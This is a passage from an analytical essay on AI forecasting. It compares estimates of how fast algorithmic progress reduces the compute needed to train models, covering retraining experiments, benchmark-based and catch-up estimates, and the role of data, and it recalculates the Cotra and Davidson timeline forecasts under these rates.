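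Another commenter objected that the ablations cover six innovations while the field has produced more than 40. Most of the commenter's examples came from DeepSeek and Kimi, two families of Chinese models, and they included an optimiser called Muon that may save about as much compute as Adam did. One of the paper's authors replied that these methods fall outside the study's period, 2012 to 2023. That reply supports the paper's total for 2023, but it doesn't justify applying the slow small-scale rate to later years.

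The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute of two other model families to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes suggested that Gopher had trained on better data, including about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher also dates from 2021 and the other two from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress over time.

Another objection is that experiments this small could miss innovations that help only in large runs. Byrnes accepts that the paper's accounting probably contains minor errors, but the commenter thought the errors could be large. Later results on mixture of experts support the commenter. If that design cuts compute sevenfold rather than twofold at 10²² FLOP, the revised total rises from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold. These results also strengthen Byrnes's argument, because the additional saving depends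 on how much compute is used.

Byrnes had found it puzzling that the first version's total came so close to Ho and colleagues', since it left out some innovations, particularly those that made long contexts practical. The revised total is lower, so the omitted innovations could account for more of Ho and colleagues' total. He also thinks the 1.6-fold gain from tokenisation is too high. It seems to come from a study of tokenisers built from English text and then used on many languages. A recent tokeniser compresses text only 0% to 15% better than GPT-2's.

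The gain at frontier scale is real, so "artefact" is too strong a word for it. A developer who trains a Transformer with 10²² FLOP uses several hundred times less compute than an LSTM would need, regardless of when the Transformer was invented. Byrnes's argument instead counts against reading the figure to mean that researchers discover enough new methods every eight months to halve the compute requirement, and would continue to do so if compute stopped growing.

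### Counting the same gain as compute and as algorithms

Byrnes suspects a similar confusion behind a well-known estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. His examples included improvements to model design and better ways of running models on hardware.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them slow the work down, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. But a forecaster who estimates compute from the number of chips, assuming constant utilisation, has already included that improvement.

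Published figures suggest that much of this engineering goes into maintaining utilisation as clusters grow. The commenter who brought up Gopher listed utilisation rates of 30% for a model trained in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this work Amodei included, so Byrnes's explanation is still a guess.

### The Chicago survey of compute-dependent advances

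Jack Sanderson and four colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion about scale a few months before Gundlach and his co-authors. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes the study, which he co-wrote. The team reviewed the published designs of several model families and sorted innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances already help at small scale, while compute-dependent ones bring little benefit, or even do harm, until the developer has a lot of compute.

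The team tested some of the innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, compared with the gains of 10 to 50 times the team attributes to the Transformer at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

The study is weaker evidence than the scaling experiments. The team ran its tests at a single model size and relied on published research to judge how the gains change with scale. One of the three compute-independent advances, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing FLOP, so it wouldn't lower the compute requirement in a compute-based forecast. The Transformer also fits the team's definition of a compute-dependent advance badly, since it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest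 runs.

That last point affects how easily researchers with little compute could find the next large improvement. Davidson has argued that they could run small experiments and extrapolate, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Both could be right about the Transformer, because a tiny experiment would have revealed a sixfold gain but given little idea of how large the gain would become at larger scale.

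### Linking the two rates in a timeline model

A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing about fourfold a year can still use the fast rate of algorithmic progress, because the historical rate already includes the contribution of compute growth. If the compute requirement is stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, using this rate also assumes that researchers will find new improvements whose benefits grow with scale, since the baseline already includes the gain from switching from LSTMs. But the forecaster can't treat algorithmic progress as independent of compute growth, or keep the fast rate if compute growth slows.

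Compute could affect algorithmic progress in two ways. Larger training runs increase the benefit of methods that developers already use, as in the LSTM comparison. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and discover new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the second effect with a standard equation from the economics of research:

growth in algorithmic efficiency ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

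The left side is the increase in efficiency per year, A is the current level of efficiency, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, the percentage growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

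Whitfill, Snodin and Becker combined this equation with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. In their forecast, the first AI system that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

These delays depend on the assumption that compute is the only limit on research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves, the growth in task length falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a larger difference, but the main model excludes the possibility that they speed up progress without more compute.

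The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect on a date. The gap is 9 OOM, physical compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, and algorithms add 0.3 OOM a year. In the "partly linked" column, 0.2 of the 0.3 OOM from algorithms depends on growth in compute, and in the last column all 0.3 does.

| Growth of physical compute | Independent rates | Partly linked | Fully proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
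| Stays at 0.6 OOM a year | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Falls to 0.3 OOM a year | 15 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Stops | 30 years | 90 years | Never |

The three cases differ only after growth in compute slows, so data from the years of rapid growth do little to distinguish them. Until that slowdown, a forecaster doesn't need to know which column is right.

Forethought's calculation gives some idea of how much progress would remain at a fixed scale. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper implies a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 at the growing compute frontier, a halving time of about seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold and the halving time is 13 months.

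Even that slower progress comes mostly from the switch to Transformers. Without it, the gains that don't depend on scale come to about 2.6-fold over the eight years, which means the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every six years. That is slower than Cotra assumed under any of her hypotheses, though the estimate leaves out better data and many recent innovations.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence for scale dependence, but they don't build it into the main calculation of their economic model, which they calibrate with Ho and colleagues' threefold rate. They summarise Gundlach and colleagues' result as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They also point out that this result undermines their assumption that a given percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities as much as the same increase in training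 compute.

The choice affects their answer to whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human staff. At the threefold rate, continued acceleration would require AI research to become about 15% more productive for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The economists put the actual increase at around 9%. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress in their formula raises the threshold to about 18% at 2.5-fold a year and to about 42% at 1.5-fold. Since the question assumes fixed training compute, using a rate measured while compute was growing understates the threshold.

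Scale dependence doesn't necessarily mean slower future progress. Forethought argues that each new level of compute may make different improvements possible, so the record at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10²⁷ or 10³². A delayed discovery could also have a larger effect, because developers would apply it to larger training runs. The Transformer would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 90 at the largest scale of 2017, but by a factor of several hundred if nobody had invented it until 2023.

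## Estimates from the capabilities of recent models

The retraining experiments and the 2024 estimate both measure how well a model predicts text, and both stop at 2023. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which teaches a model that already predicts text to follow instructions or to reason step by step before answering. Several researchers have therefore estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, which cover newer models and are closer to what forecasts of transformative AI try to predict.

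### A common scale for 179 models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four co-authors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around the short useful life of most benchmarks by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is again the logistic curve, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can still be compared through other models tested on both. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute.

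They then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, the team estimated k only within families of models that share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, which is a halving time of less than five months.

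The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold. Together, the confidence intervals range from no gain to 50-fold. The team distrusts the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the gain was only 2.7-fold. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

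The equation also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict. The team had too few models to test the assumption.

Progress may also have sped up during the period. The capability of the best models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that began several months before the rise of reasoning models. However, the team's method for detecting acceleration also found it in 38% of simulations that contained none.

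### Catching up with earlier models

The team also tried a simpler method, which they considered unreliable. They took a narrow band of capability and tracked the lowest training compute used to reach it over time. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this as its main method. Scher set thresholds at every five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed to reach a threshold falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year in an average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most,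 rounded to 60 in the title.

A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Their developers had used enormous compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so any later model that matched them would look like a large advance. Scher had already refitted the lines with one model left out at a time, and replied that the slopes mostly stayed steep. Dropping both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim about the two models but still thought the method unreliable, because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

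The individual lines support that complaint. Each is based on eight models or fewer, and their slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out the steepest line, for a score of 45, reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary.

Other problems push the estimate upwards. Choosing the model with the lowest compute favours models whose compute has been underestimated, and two such errors produced a rate of 200-fold in an early version. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, or train them on text that contains the test questions. Newer models often reason at length, which reduces the training compute they need but increases the computation needed to run them. In Scher's example, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat one released 7.5 months earlier while using an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote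 about seven times as much text to complete the index, and by Scher's estimate cost about 11 times as much to run.

Scher allowed for some of this uncertainty with an overall guess of 20-fold a year and an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

### Why catching up is faster than going first

Scher's figure describes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much less compute developers need to reach a new capability with better algorithms than they would have needed with older methods. It is much harder to measure, because nobody trains a very large model with the older methods for comparison.

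Developers catching up to an existing capability can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The first model to reach a capability has no such teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so their comparisons leave out the teacher's. Later developers also know that the capability is achievable, and often how someone achieved it.

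The first transformative model would by definition be at the frontier, so a forecaster who used the catch-up rate would probably expect it too soon. However, Hernandez and Brown suggested that efficiency may improve faster before a capability first appears, so frontier progress need not be slow.

It is unclear how much distillation affects the Rosetta Stone estimate. The main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled, and including them lowers the result only from sixfold to fivefold. But developers rarely disclose distillation, and the team thought that even o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, might have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

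Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in the same data. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modeled each score as a function of the model's training compute, release period and developer. This allows for some developers being more efficient than others, which partly answers Whitfill's objection to treating all laboratories as equally good.

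Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Catch-up was faster. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold from January 2023, or at least sixfold a year. When small developers are included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. Both choices of developers are defensible, but the resulting catch-up rates differ tenfold.

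Mertens and colleagues found that compute alone could account for the entire rise in the best score at the frontier. This probably overstates the role of compute, because their best early model is Llama 2 70B, which was weaker than GPT-4 even though GPT-4 had come out several months earlier. Training compute rises nearly 5,000-fold in less than two years between Llama 2 and their best late model, GPT-4.5, while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year.

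Some evidence suggests that, on many tasks, the best score achievable with a given amount of compute has barely changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this limit from about 7,000 model checkpoints dating from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, a limit fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Fast catch-up may therefore be concentrated in subjects such as mathematics, which recent indices test heavily.

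### The cost of repeating GPT-2 and GPT-3

Another approach is to estimate how much compute newer methods would need to match a well-known model. According to an estimate from early 2024, OpenAI could train a model as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, with about 170 times less compute, a gain of 3.6-fold a year. The estimate excluded training on text written by GPT-4, on the grounds that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. This makes it more relevant to Cotra's question than most catch-up figures.

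The figure comes from multiplying five separate savings, with medians between 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold, rather than from training the model. The largest saving is for methods that OpenAI and Google had supposedly discovered but not published, and it could be from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Without it, the total falls to about 50-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations also showed that the combined saving can be much smaller than the product of the separate savings.

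Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Ho inferred a gain of two- to fivefold a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. Here too, some of the improvement may come from distillation or longer reasoning.

For GPT-2, there is Karpathy's nanochat, which matches its score for about 600 times less money than OpenAI spent seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests how that factor might break down:

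| Source of the saving | Factor | Reduces FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Engineering for a particular set-up | 2.5× | Mostly no |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Better training data | 8× | Yes |

Only the last two rows clearly count as algorithmic progress in a compute-based forecast. Together they give a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year. This is a halving time of about 16 months, the same as in the ImageNet retraining study.

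Byrnes offers the split only as a plausibility check. Gundlach's breakdown of Karpathy's 2024 replication attributed just a factor of three to fewer FLOP. The 2024 replication cost nine times as much as the later one, so both breakdowns could be roughly right, but neither is based on an experiment that changed one ingredient at a time.

Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year is also partly about cost. He described innovations that typically save a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He started from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which is the ImageNet rate. He thought progress had sped up since then, and noted that the estimate left out efficiency and hardware.

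That remark supports part of Byrnes's charge of double counting. In another of Byrnes's examples, engineers make training 1.3 times cheaper by adapting a training method to a new chip that can work with less precise numbers. The saving might appear both in a list of algorithmic advances and in the chip's price-performance. Amodei's figure therefore can't be converted into a reduction in FLOP.

### How much of the gain is better data

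If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, it falls a million-fold in six years, roughly the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that differences in the models' design could explain so large a gain, and thinks much of it comes from data. Millidge (2025) had already argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers had moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they wanted, and were spending heavily on it. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were beginning to matter more, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning and the Muon optimiser.

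In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models from scratch on combinations of these, with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and text collections needed to match the 2019 result.

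| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 months |

If the two gains were fully independent, the combined gain would be 44-fold. Patel and Han consider them mostly independent, because the sum of separate effects for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. The joint gain is much lower than 44-fold, which suggests either that the two gains overlap more than Patel and Han think or that the results are very noisy, which is likely with such small models.

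The halving time therefore depends heavily on whether data counts as part of algorithmic progress. If data is included, as in most forecasts, the halving time is shorter than two years, the fastest that Cotra assumed. Excluding data makes it close to her slowest assumption, three and a half years.

The balance may be different in large models. A small network can store little information, so careful filtering of its training data helps it a lot. A large one can make use of more mediocre text, and filtering too strictly would mean training it on the same material many times. The experiments also gave every model the same tokeniser and short passages, which hides some improvements in design. Other improvements help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, which makes more compute usable but doesn't reduce the amount a small model needs. A forecaster who assumes that developers can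 use all the compute they can afford is already assuming these improvements.

The choice of text collection also matters. One newer collection did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because its patents, court opinions and scientific papers helped little on these benchmarks. But in nanochat, replacing one modern collection with another, with no other changes, cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's score by about 27%, according to *AutoData* (2026).

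Gains from filtering can't continue indefinitely, because most of the collections are selected from the same archive of web pages. AI-generated text might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. If progress has come mainly from data, forecasters have some reason to expect the trend to slow unless new sources replace the web.

### Pooling the estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates into an average of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.2-fold a year, which is based on the falling price of using open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among the eight-month estimate for language models, the nine-month estimate for ImageNet,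 and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' retraining result that doesn't depend on scale.

Tadepalli chose these weights to answer a different question, whether AI research could accelerate itself without more hardware. For that question, the efficiency of running models matters more than the efficiency of training them. Averaging only the three training estimates would give about a twofold gain a year, halving the compute needed for training roughly every 12 months. That average would still mix rates measured while compute was growing with one that excludes the effect of that growth.

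The pool leaves out the benchmark-based estimates of training efficiency, and none of its three training estimates covers post-training. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Early reasoning models gave a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to establish a yearly trend. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined.

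The table sets out the main estimates, with figures in brackets for the range where the source gives one.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Quality of translation | 2014–2017 | 3.9× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | From 2012 | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×, for halving times of 25.4 to 3.55 months) |
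| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text-prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Text-prediction loss at frontier scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.5× |
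| Mertens and colleagues, catch-up | 15% on MMLU-Pro, major developers | 2023–2025 | At least 6× |
| GPT-3 comparison | GPT-3's general ability | 2020–2024 | 3.6× |
| Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b | MMLU score | 2020–2025 | 2× to 5× |
| Byrnes, nanochat | GPT-2's score on 22 evaluations | 2019–2026 | 1.7× |
| Amodei | Not specified | 2025 | 4× |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
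| Tadepalli | Varies among the four estimates | Mixed | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) |

Cotra needed to estimate how much the FLOP required to train the first transformative model would fall each year, starting from 2020 algorithms. The Rosetta Stone estimate is the closest to this quantity because it covers the most capable models across many kinds of task and is meant to exclude distillation. However, its central value depends on 12 Llama models, and the team's alternative calculation gives less than half that value.

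Patel and Han start close to the right point. Their 2019 baseline is already a Transformer, so their result does not credit later years with gains from the switch from LSTMs. But their largest training runs used about a millionth of the compute of the largest run in 2023, so their result could miss gains that appear only at scale. The GPT-3 comparison starts in the right year and rules out help from stronger models, but it relies on guesses about unpublished methods.

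These three estimates range from 1.6-fold to sixfold a year, all above Cotra's fastest assumption of 1.41-fold. Scher's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold differs most from the quantity Cotra needed, because the models it tracks could learn from others that had already reached the same level.

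## Recalculated forecasts: how much of the shift the slow assumption explains

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that by early 2026 forecasts of human-level AI mostly ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about 2050. Alexander thinks she got most of her model right, including the growth in spending on training, and blames the late date mainly on the slow algorithmic progress she assumed.

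Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the newer forecasts may be wrong too. But anyone can put newer figures into the old models and see how far each figure moves the predicted date.

### Alexander's comparison of growth rates

Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's measurements give 3.0. Alexander puts the yearly growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold in the two forecasts and 10.7-fold in reality. The rest of the difference comes from physical compute. He says both forecasts were nearly right about spending and the price of computation but did not account for training runs getting longer.

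These rates multiply, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale:

algorithmic share of the gap = ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.84 ÷ 1.09 = 77%

The 3.6 fits Cotra's projection for the 2020s, although Alexander also gives it as the measured growth of physical compute alone, which makes it look doubtful. The projection rises from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025 (a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar), then grows 1.87-fold a year. Growth from 2020 to 2030 therefore averages 2.8-fold a year, and multiplying by 1.3 gives 3.6.

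Cotra expected effective compute to grow only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Relative to that forecast, she was also further off on physical compute, and the algorithmic share of the gap drops to about 56%.

The measured rates are uncertain too. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, the 77% falls to 59%. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but the retraining experiments suggest that part of such gains depends on growth in compute. The algorithmic share is 65% with the 2.1-fold yearly gain from those experiments and 43% with Patel and Han's 1.6-fold gain.

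### The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

Alexander took the measured rates from John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025 and published the results on the forum LessWrong. The model estimates when AI will reach "full automation", the point at which it can perform practically all economic tasks. The interactive version gives 2040 with Davidson's own settings, a few years earlier than the median of his full simulations.

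The first of Crox's two changes was to raise the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, with physical compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold. He kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for r, the number of times efficiency doubles whenever research doubles. To get threefold progress, he therefore needed research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3), although Davidson had expected growth of 20% to 25%. Crox could instead have kept Davidson's research growth and raised r to between about five and six. That would probably have given an earlier date, because any research done by AI systems would improve efficiency more.

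The second change was to the training requirement. Davidson had based it on the brain, as Cotra did, and settled on 10³⁶ FLOP. Crox based it on the AI systems of late 2024. He estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP in terms of 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. If going from 1% to 100% automation takes six OOM of effective compute, as Davidson had assumed, full automation requires about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four OOM less than Davidson's figure.

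Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. His evidence includes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the best models of the time did about as well as human researchers working for four hours. He considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% would raise the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The result therefore depends more on the six OOM, which are still Davidson's guess.

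| Change to Davidson's settings | Full automation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | None |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 | About 5 years |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 | 8 years |
| Both | Late 2028 | About 11 years |

The separate shifts add up to 13 years, but the combined shift is only 11, because faster growth saves less time when the gap is smaller. Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth rates. That is close to their share if we change them first, which accounts for five of the 11 years. If we lower the requirement first, they account for only about three years. Averaged over the two orders, their share is a little over a third.

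Algorithms are responsible for only part of that third. In Davidson's settings they improved about 1.25-fold a year, and raising this to threefold accounts for about 56% of the increase in growth on a logarithmic scale, or two to three of the 11 years. The true contribution is probably somewhat larger, because Davidson's model caps training at 10% of the world's AI chips. Faster growth in that share only means reaching the cap sooner, while algorithms can keep improving.

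With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander reports 2030 for Crox's recalculation "with Epoch's numbers", but that date is an average of three scenarios, each of which also lowers the requirement. They reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Crox calculated them partly in a spreadsheet, and in the middle scenario he assumed that growth slows over time to 2.5-fold a year for physical compute and 2.25-fold for algorithms.

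The latest of the three scenarios holds algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year, in response to criticism of Epoch AI's method. It also assumes that compute growth slows seriously and that full automation requires 10³⁵ FLOP, only one order of magnitude less than Davidson assumed. Full automation still arrives five years earlier than in the original model, because AI systems start to speed up research in the early 2030s. A forecaster can therefore reject the threefold rate and still expect full automation well before 2040.

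### The ceiling on algorithmic gains

Alexander also claims that correcting only the assumptions about algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Crox's rerun can't confirm or refute this, because it uses Davidson's model, which has diminishing returns to research instead of Cotra's low ceilings on algorithmic gains. In Cotra's model, faster progress reaches those ceilings sooner.

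A simplified calculation shows the effect. It uses only the medium-horizon hypothesis, which Alexander says gives nearly the same result as Cotra's full mixture. The requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 11 OOM above GPT-3. Suppose that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year from 2020, or 0.447 OOM, with no limit on spending. The time needed to close the gap is then:

- halving every two years, no ceiling: 11 ÷ (0.447 + 0.151) = 18.4 years
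- halving every eight months, no ceiling: 11 ÷ (0.447 + 0.452) = 12.2 years
- halving every eight months, ceiling of 3 OOM: (11 − 3) ÷ 0.447 = 17.9 years

With the ceiling in place, algorithms improve by three orders of magnitude in less than seven years and then stop improving. The other eight orders of magnitude must come from physical compute alone, which takes almost as long as closing the whole gap would have taken with slow algorithmic progress.

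| Halving time | Ceiling of 3 OOM | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18.8 years | 18.4 years |
| 8 months | 17.9 years | 12.2 years |

The top-left entry uses Cotra's own rate and ceiling, including the gradual flattening of her logistic curve. Correcting only the rate moves the forecast less than a year earlier, and removing only the ceiling moves it about five months earlier. Doing both moves it more than six and a half years earlier. Either assumption alone preserves most of the delay, so it makes little sense to attribute the delay to just one of them.

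Growth of 2.8-fold a year matches Cotra's average for the 2020s but is faster than she projects for later years. The next table therefore recalculates the dates using her path for spending and prices from 2025, including her limit on spending of 1% of GDP. Algorithmic gains also count from 2025, as in her model. The dates are for the median requirement under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Cotra's rate and ceiling | Eight months, Cotra's ceiling | Eight months, no ceiling |
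|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2034 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2046 | 2044 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2041 |

Under the long-horizon hypothesis, the faster rate makes no visible difference to the forecast date as long as the ceiling stays. Algorithmic progress reaches the ceiling of 4 orders of magnitude well before the 2060s at either rate, so the date depends on how quickly physical compute supplies the rest. Without the ceiling, the date is 22 years earlier.

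Alexander is right only if correcting algorithmic progress includes removing the ceiling. Even without the ceiling, the medium-horizon date is 2036. To reach 2030, a forecaster must also assume that compute grows faster or that less of it is needed.

He suggests Cotra could have noticed the problem if she had used a probability distribution for the halving time and tested how sensitive the forecast was to it. The table makes this doubtful. Cutting the halving time from two years to eight months moves the medium-horizon date by only two years unless the ceiling also changes. A test that varied one input at a time would probably have made algorithmic progress look unimportant.

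Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon matters little compared with algorithmic progress, because the rate of progress has exponential effects. At Cotra's rates, the horizon matters more, with 26 years between the short-horizon and long-horizon dates. With fast progress and no ceiling, the difference shrinks to ten years, so his argument is stronger if algorithms improve as quickly as he thinks they do.

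Measured progress can partly test the ceilings. If the compute requirement has halved every eight months since 2020, algorithms should reach the medium-horizon ceiling of 3 OOM by about 2027, and further progress would show that the ceiling was too low. But at Patel and Han's rate of about 1.6-fold a year, algorithms have gained only about 1.2 OOM since 2020, and it is too early to tell whether the ceiling was too low.

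### How much of the error was in the evidence

Cotra's rate was slower than the later measurements for two reasons. The ImageNet study gave a slower rate than later studies of language models, and Cotra then slowed it further. We can separate the two effects by counting halvings per year:

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2024 estimate | 8 months | 1.5 |
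| ImageNet retraining study | 16 months | 0.75 |
| Cotra's weighted average | 2.4 years | About 0.4 |

Cotra's assumption and the 2024 estimate differ by about 1.1 halvings a year. Of this, 0.75, or about two thirds, comes from starting with the ImageNet result, and the remaining third comes from her adjustment to it. If she had used the ImageNet result unchanged, her assumption would still have been well below the 2024 estimate.

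This split also depends on the true rate. At the 2.1-fold yearly gain from the revised retraining experiments, or about 1.07 halvings a year, the evidence and the adjustment contribute equally. At Patel and Han's rate of about 0.65 halvings a year, the ImageNet rate was already slightly too fast, so Cotra would have been right to lower it, but she lowered it too much.

### Cotra's own revision in 2022

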